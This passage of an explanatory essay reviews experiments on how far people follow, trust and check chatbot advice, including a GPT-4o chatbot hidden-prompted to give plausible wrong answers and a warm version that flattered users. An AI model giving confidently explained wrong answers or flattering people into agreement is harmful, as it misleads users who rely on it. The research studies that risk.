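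In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden prompts made the chatbot give the correct answer to some randomly chosen problems and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half the problems. When they did, they followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

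The second figure makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer without its help. People working alone solved only 45.8% of the problems. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its advice was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, whether or not they consulted it. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all problems. If it affected only the 52.8% of problems on which people consulted the chatbot, the loss on those was

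14.3 / 0.528 = 27 percentage points

Wrong advice caused errors in about 27 of every 100 answers for which people consulted the chatbot. In most of the other cases where people followed wrong advice, they would probably have answered incorrectly without it.

Following wrong advice also doesn't prove that someone failed to think about it. A participant might have read the explanation, compared it with her own first guess and found that the two agreed. But a user who is given a wrong visa deadline usually has no first guess to compare it with.

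Shaw and Nave do not consider surrender always irrational, and the chatbot in this experiment was useful on balance. About half of its advice was wrong, but people with access to it solved about 51% of the problems, roughly 5 percentage points more than people without it. Their confidence rose by more, from 65.3 to 77.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. If confidence is treated as an estimate of one's own accuracy, the trust inflation formula gives about 6 points, though the cause here was access to a chatbot, not an instruction. Confidence also did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

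### What reduced surrender

Two further experiments tested whether time pressure, or rewards and feedback, change how often people follow wrong advice. In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per problem. In the third, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right. The percentages in the table cover only problems on which people consulted the chatbot.

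| Experiment and condition | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| First, no time limit | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per problem | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Time pressure made people worse at the problems but hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice. Payment and feedback together raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, but they still accepted more than half of it.

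Payment and feedback also helped people when they had no chatbot. Everyone in the third experiment solved one problem without it, and accuracy on that problem was 42.4% without payment and feedback and 64.2% with them. On problems where the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 30.7% and 45.5%, respectively. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points without payment and feedback and by about 19 with them, and the difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance. People became better at the problems, but there is no sign that wrong advice did them less harm.

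Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their results can't show which of the two mattered. The visa user has a reason to care about accuracy, since missing a deadline could matter far more to her than 20 cents. But she gets no feedback after each answer about whether it was right.

### Overestimating ChatGPT's help

In the first experiment in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Welsch and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test and had to use ChatGPT at least once per problem. On average, they scored 13.0 and estimated afterwards that they had scored 16.5. They were only slightly more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, with average ratings of 82 and 77 out of 100.

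On average, the participants also estimated that they would have scored 11.6 without ChatGPT, so they thought it had added about 5 points. Earlier test-takers without AI scored about 3 points less than the ChatGPT users, which suggests that the real benefit was smaller. This comparison is only approximate, because the earlier test-takers came from another study and may have differed in ability.

Participants also estimated how many of the 20 problems ChatGPT would solve on its own, which comes close to measuring believed accuracy. Their average estimate rose from 16.5 before the task to 17.7 after it, while ChatGPT solved 68%, or about 13.7. The large spread of the estimates implies that a few people entered impossible numbers above 20. But Fernandes and colleagues also divided participants into four groups by score, and the two groups without such a spread had final averages of 17.7 and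 18.0. People's opinion of ChatGPT thus seems to have improved while they used it, although it got about a third of the problems wrong and no one had told them which.

*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a second experiment in which 452 people either used ChatGPT or worked alone. Participants could earn a bonus if their estimated score matched their real one. ChatGPT users still overestimated their scores despite the bonus, which gave them no new information about which answers were wrong.

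### Would more prompting help?

*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an announcement of the study by the Finnish research institute HIIT, reports that most users rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per problem. The logs from the first experiment contain 11,944 prompts, an average of 2.4 per problem, so a minority of users must have sent many more. About three quarters of the prompts were more or less copies of the problem text. The researchers classified 145 of the 246 participants as relying heavily on ChatGPT, based on the participants' own descriptions of how they had used it.

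According to HIIT, the researchers think that encouraging or requiring people to write several prompts might help them judge their own performance, because a longer exchange would give them more clues about whether an answer is right. This conflicts with the claim that writing instructions makes people too trusting. If the researchers are right, users who tell a chatbot more about what they want might form a more realistic view of it.

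The researchers did not test the suggestion, and their first experiment offers it little support. Thirty-one participants described ChatGPT as a partner in solving the problems. They overestimated their scores by 5.1 points on average, compared with 3.8 among the people who relied on it heavily. Fernandes and colleagues found that these approaches had no significant effect on how well people judged their scores. The groups were also based on how people described their behavior, which may not match the number of prompts they sent.

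The suggestion probably applies to some kinds of prompt more than others. A follow-up question such as "why can't it be option C?" can expose a gap in the chatbot's reasoning, but a standing instruction to be accurate can't, because the user writes it before seeing the answer. Longer exchanges could therefore improve people's judgement even if standing instructions make it worse.

### Trust and reported checking

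*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) found almost no correlation between how much people trusted chatbots and how much they said they checked the answers. It surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots every day. They rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements including "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and one about double-checking information before acting on it. The correlation between these two ratings was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), where −1 would mean that the most trusting people always checked least and 0 means no linear relationship.

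Most participants (67%) said they double-checked the chatbot's answers, while 37% said they generally trusted them. One wrote that they usually trust the chatbot when they have given it all the necessary data, but always check its response. Pyae concludes that frequent users check answers out of habit, largely regardless of how much they trust the chatbot.

The survey also asked whether people often had the chatbot rephrase, shorten or improve its answers. Those who did tended to trust it slightly more, with a correlation of 0.23. Shaping an answer may raise trust, but people who already trust the chatbot may also be more likely to ask it for revisions. When Pyae used people's rank order instead of their exact ratings, the correlation fell to 0.13 and was no longer statistically significant.

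The near-zero correlation between trust and checking depends partly on five people who gave the same rating to every statement. Someone who answers 5 throughout appears both very trusting and very careful, which pushes the correlation upwards. Without these five, the correlation was −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. That is still not significant, but it is consistent with trusting people checking slightly less.

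Measuring each attitude with a single statement also hides relationships. People interpret a statement differently or answer carelessly, and this noise weakens any correlation. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect measurement. If both were 0.5, a true correlation of −0.30 would appear as −0.15. Pyae accordingly presents the result as evidence against a moderate or strong relationship and not as proof that there is none.

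More statements would not solve every problem. People who think they should check answers may say they do even when they don't, and the Gemini users' stated intentions to check facts have the same weakness. A survey taken at one point in time also compares different people, while the claim is about how one person changes. Careful people might check often however much they trust the AI, and each of them could still check less after writing an instruction.

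### Checking recorded by the browser

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a button opened a web search. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

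People differed widely in how much they checked. Eighty-two opened at least one ordinary website for every question, 63 never opened one, and the rest did so for some questions. There was no detectable difference in how often people opened a website when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong, which suggests that they couldn't tell which answers were wrong by looking at them.

People with higher trust checked less often. Converting the researchers' statistical model roughly into percentages, a person with average trust opened a website for a little over half of the questions, while someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher did so for a little over a third. People with higher trust were also more likely to send the chatbot further messages, so some may have asked it to check its own answers, like the lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given were real.

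This is better evidence than a survey of what people say they do, but it doesn't establish that trust reduced checking, because Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task. Someone who looked up all six answers may have lowered her trust rating because she found that the chatbot was often wrong. Shaw and Nave, who found that trusting people were more likely to follow wrong advice, also asked about trust at the end. To establish which affected the other, researchers would have to measure trust before the first question or, better, change it experimentally.

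Participants may also have checked more than people usually do. They had agreed to install a browser extension that recorded their browsing, they had a search button in front of them, and they earned 10 pence for each correct answer. Many other people left the study after reading the introduction, probably because of the extension.

Opening more websites was not associated with more correct answers. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict and taken the wrong options from misleading search results, so people who searched could easily find a page that supported the chatbot's mistake. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but this may be because they differed from the other participants in other ways. The visa user can check the embassy's website instead of a page of search results, so she has more to lose by no longer checking than these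 participants had.

People were also more likely to open a website, and much less likely to agree with the chatbot's answer, when they thought the question was difficult for it. That made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and less accurate when it was right. An accuracy instruction could plausibly affect how difficult people think a question is for the chatbot. If the visa user thinks her instruction has made deadlines an easy subject for it, she may stop looking them up, even if she hasn't decided to trust it in general.

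The chatbot's tone had a smaller effect. Half of the participants used a warm version that praised their questions and added emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than participants who used the neutral version, although the difference in accuracy was not significant. Users often ask for a friendlier or blunter tone, so these requests could change how they treat errors even if the number of errors stays the same.

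### How much an instruction could add

None of these experiments varied what users told the chatbot to do. The closest is a small experiment in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana, 2024), in which sixteen people used two assistants based on GPT-4 for tasks in PowerPoint and Excel. One was an ordinary chatbot. The other could draw on the software's documentation and suggested improvements to each prompt.

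The second assistant gave more accurate and relevant answers, but participants' ratings of the two did not differ significantly. Participants often followed instructions word for word, even wrong ones, and most struggled to understand how their prompts affected the answers. At face value, accuracy rose while trust stayed the same, which is the opposite of trust inflation. However, 16 people are too few to rule out a sizeable change in trust, and the second assistant's extra documentation may have caused the improvement. Participants also received advice on their prompts and did not ask for accuracy on their own.

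Writing instructions for an AI may do little to increase people's reliance on it if that reliance is already high. If people already follow 80% of the wrong advice they receive, writing instructions can raise that figure by at most 20 percentage points. Similarly, participants who think ChatGPT would solve nearly 18 of 20 problems can raise their estimate by only about 2. A study that found no effect among such people would not show that writing instructions is harmless for everyone.

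There is more room in how often people turn to the chatbot. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, people consulted it on 52.8% of the problems for which it gave wrong advice and followed that advice 79.8% of the time, so they adopted its wrong answer on

0.528 × 0.798 = 42%

of these problems. If an instruction persuaded them to consult it every time and they followed it just as often, the figure would rise to 80%.

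An instruction can reduce checking only among people who already check. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 63 of the 199 participants never opened a website, while 82 always did. The visa user belonged with those 82 during her first few days. If an instruction reduced checking by 20 percentage points among everyone except the 63, the average reduction across all 199 would be only 14 points. Researchers who want to detect the effect should therefore recruit people who already check.

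Such an experiment would be easier because people are consistent in whether they check answers. In the statistical model, trust and the other measured factors left some of the variation in checking unexplained, and about 90% of that remainder was between people rather than between one person's questions. If someone looked up six answers in a row, wrote an accuracy instruction, and then looked up only two of the next six, the change would be easy to notice. Researchers would still need a second group of checkers who write no instruction, because some people will check less as they get tired.

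### Ways to increase checking

Easy access to other sources helps but does not fully restore people's judgement. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered medical questions with an AI and could also search the web. Those who searched agreed with the AI less blindly and were more accurate, but overall, people with the AI were still less accurate than people without it.

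Knowledge of AI has mixed effects. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about chatbots checked no more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, people with more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. Knowing how chatbots work may help people recognise a particular error without helping them judge how many they have missed.

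Other researchers have tried using feedback to make people reflect on their own thinking. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested this with 704 people and reports that the feedback reduced how much of the work they left to an AI assistant but did not make them better at predicting their results. On a final six-question test, people who had received the feedback underestimated their scores by 0.60 points, compared with 0.53 for those who had used the AI without it, a difference well within chance. An intervention can thus change people's behavior without correcting their beliefs. The visa user would benefit from a habit of checking even if she continued to overestimate the chatbot.

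HIIT quotes another proposal from Daniela da Silva Fernandes, who led the ChatGPT study. She suggests that the AI could ask users to explain their reasoning further, so that they discover what they have not understood. This might work for a logic problem, but it would not show the visa user that a date is outdated.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested a feature that prompts users to verify information. The 477 participants used an AI assistant that gave them misinformation. Some had no verification feature, some saw only a cue about verification, some had to use the feature, and others could choose whether to use it. The assistant was also either more or less conversational. People trusted the more conversational version more, but acting on the verification feature made the misinformation less credible to them.

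The group that had to use the feature is important, because people who verify by choice may have been suspicious already. But the assistant spread misinformation, so lower credibility counted as a success, and a feature that made people doubt everything would have passed the same test. Researchers need to include correct answers as well to tell whether a feature helps people spot errors or just makes them more doubtful. With payment and feedback, people in Shaw and Nave's experiment rejected more of the wrong advice and still accepted at least as much of the correct advice.
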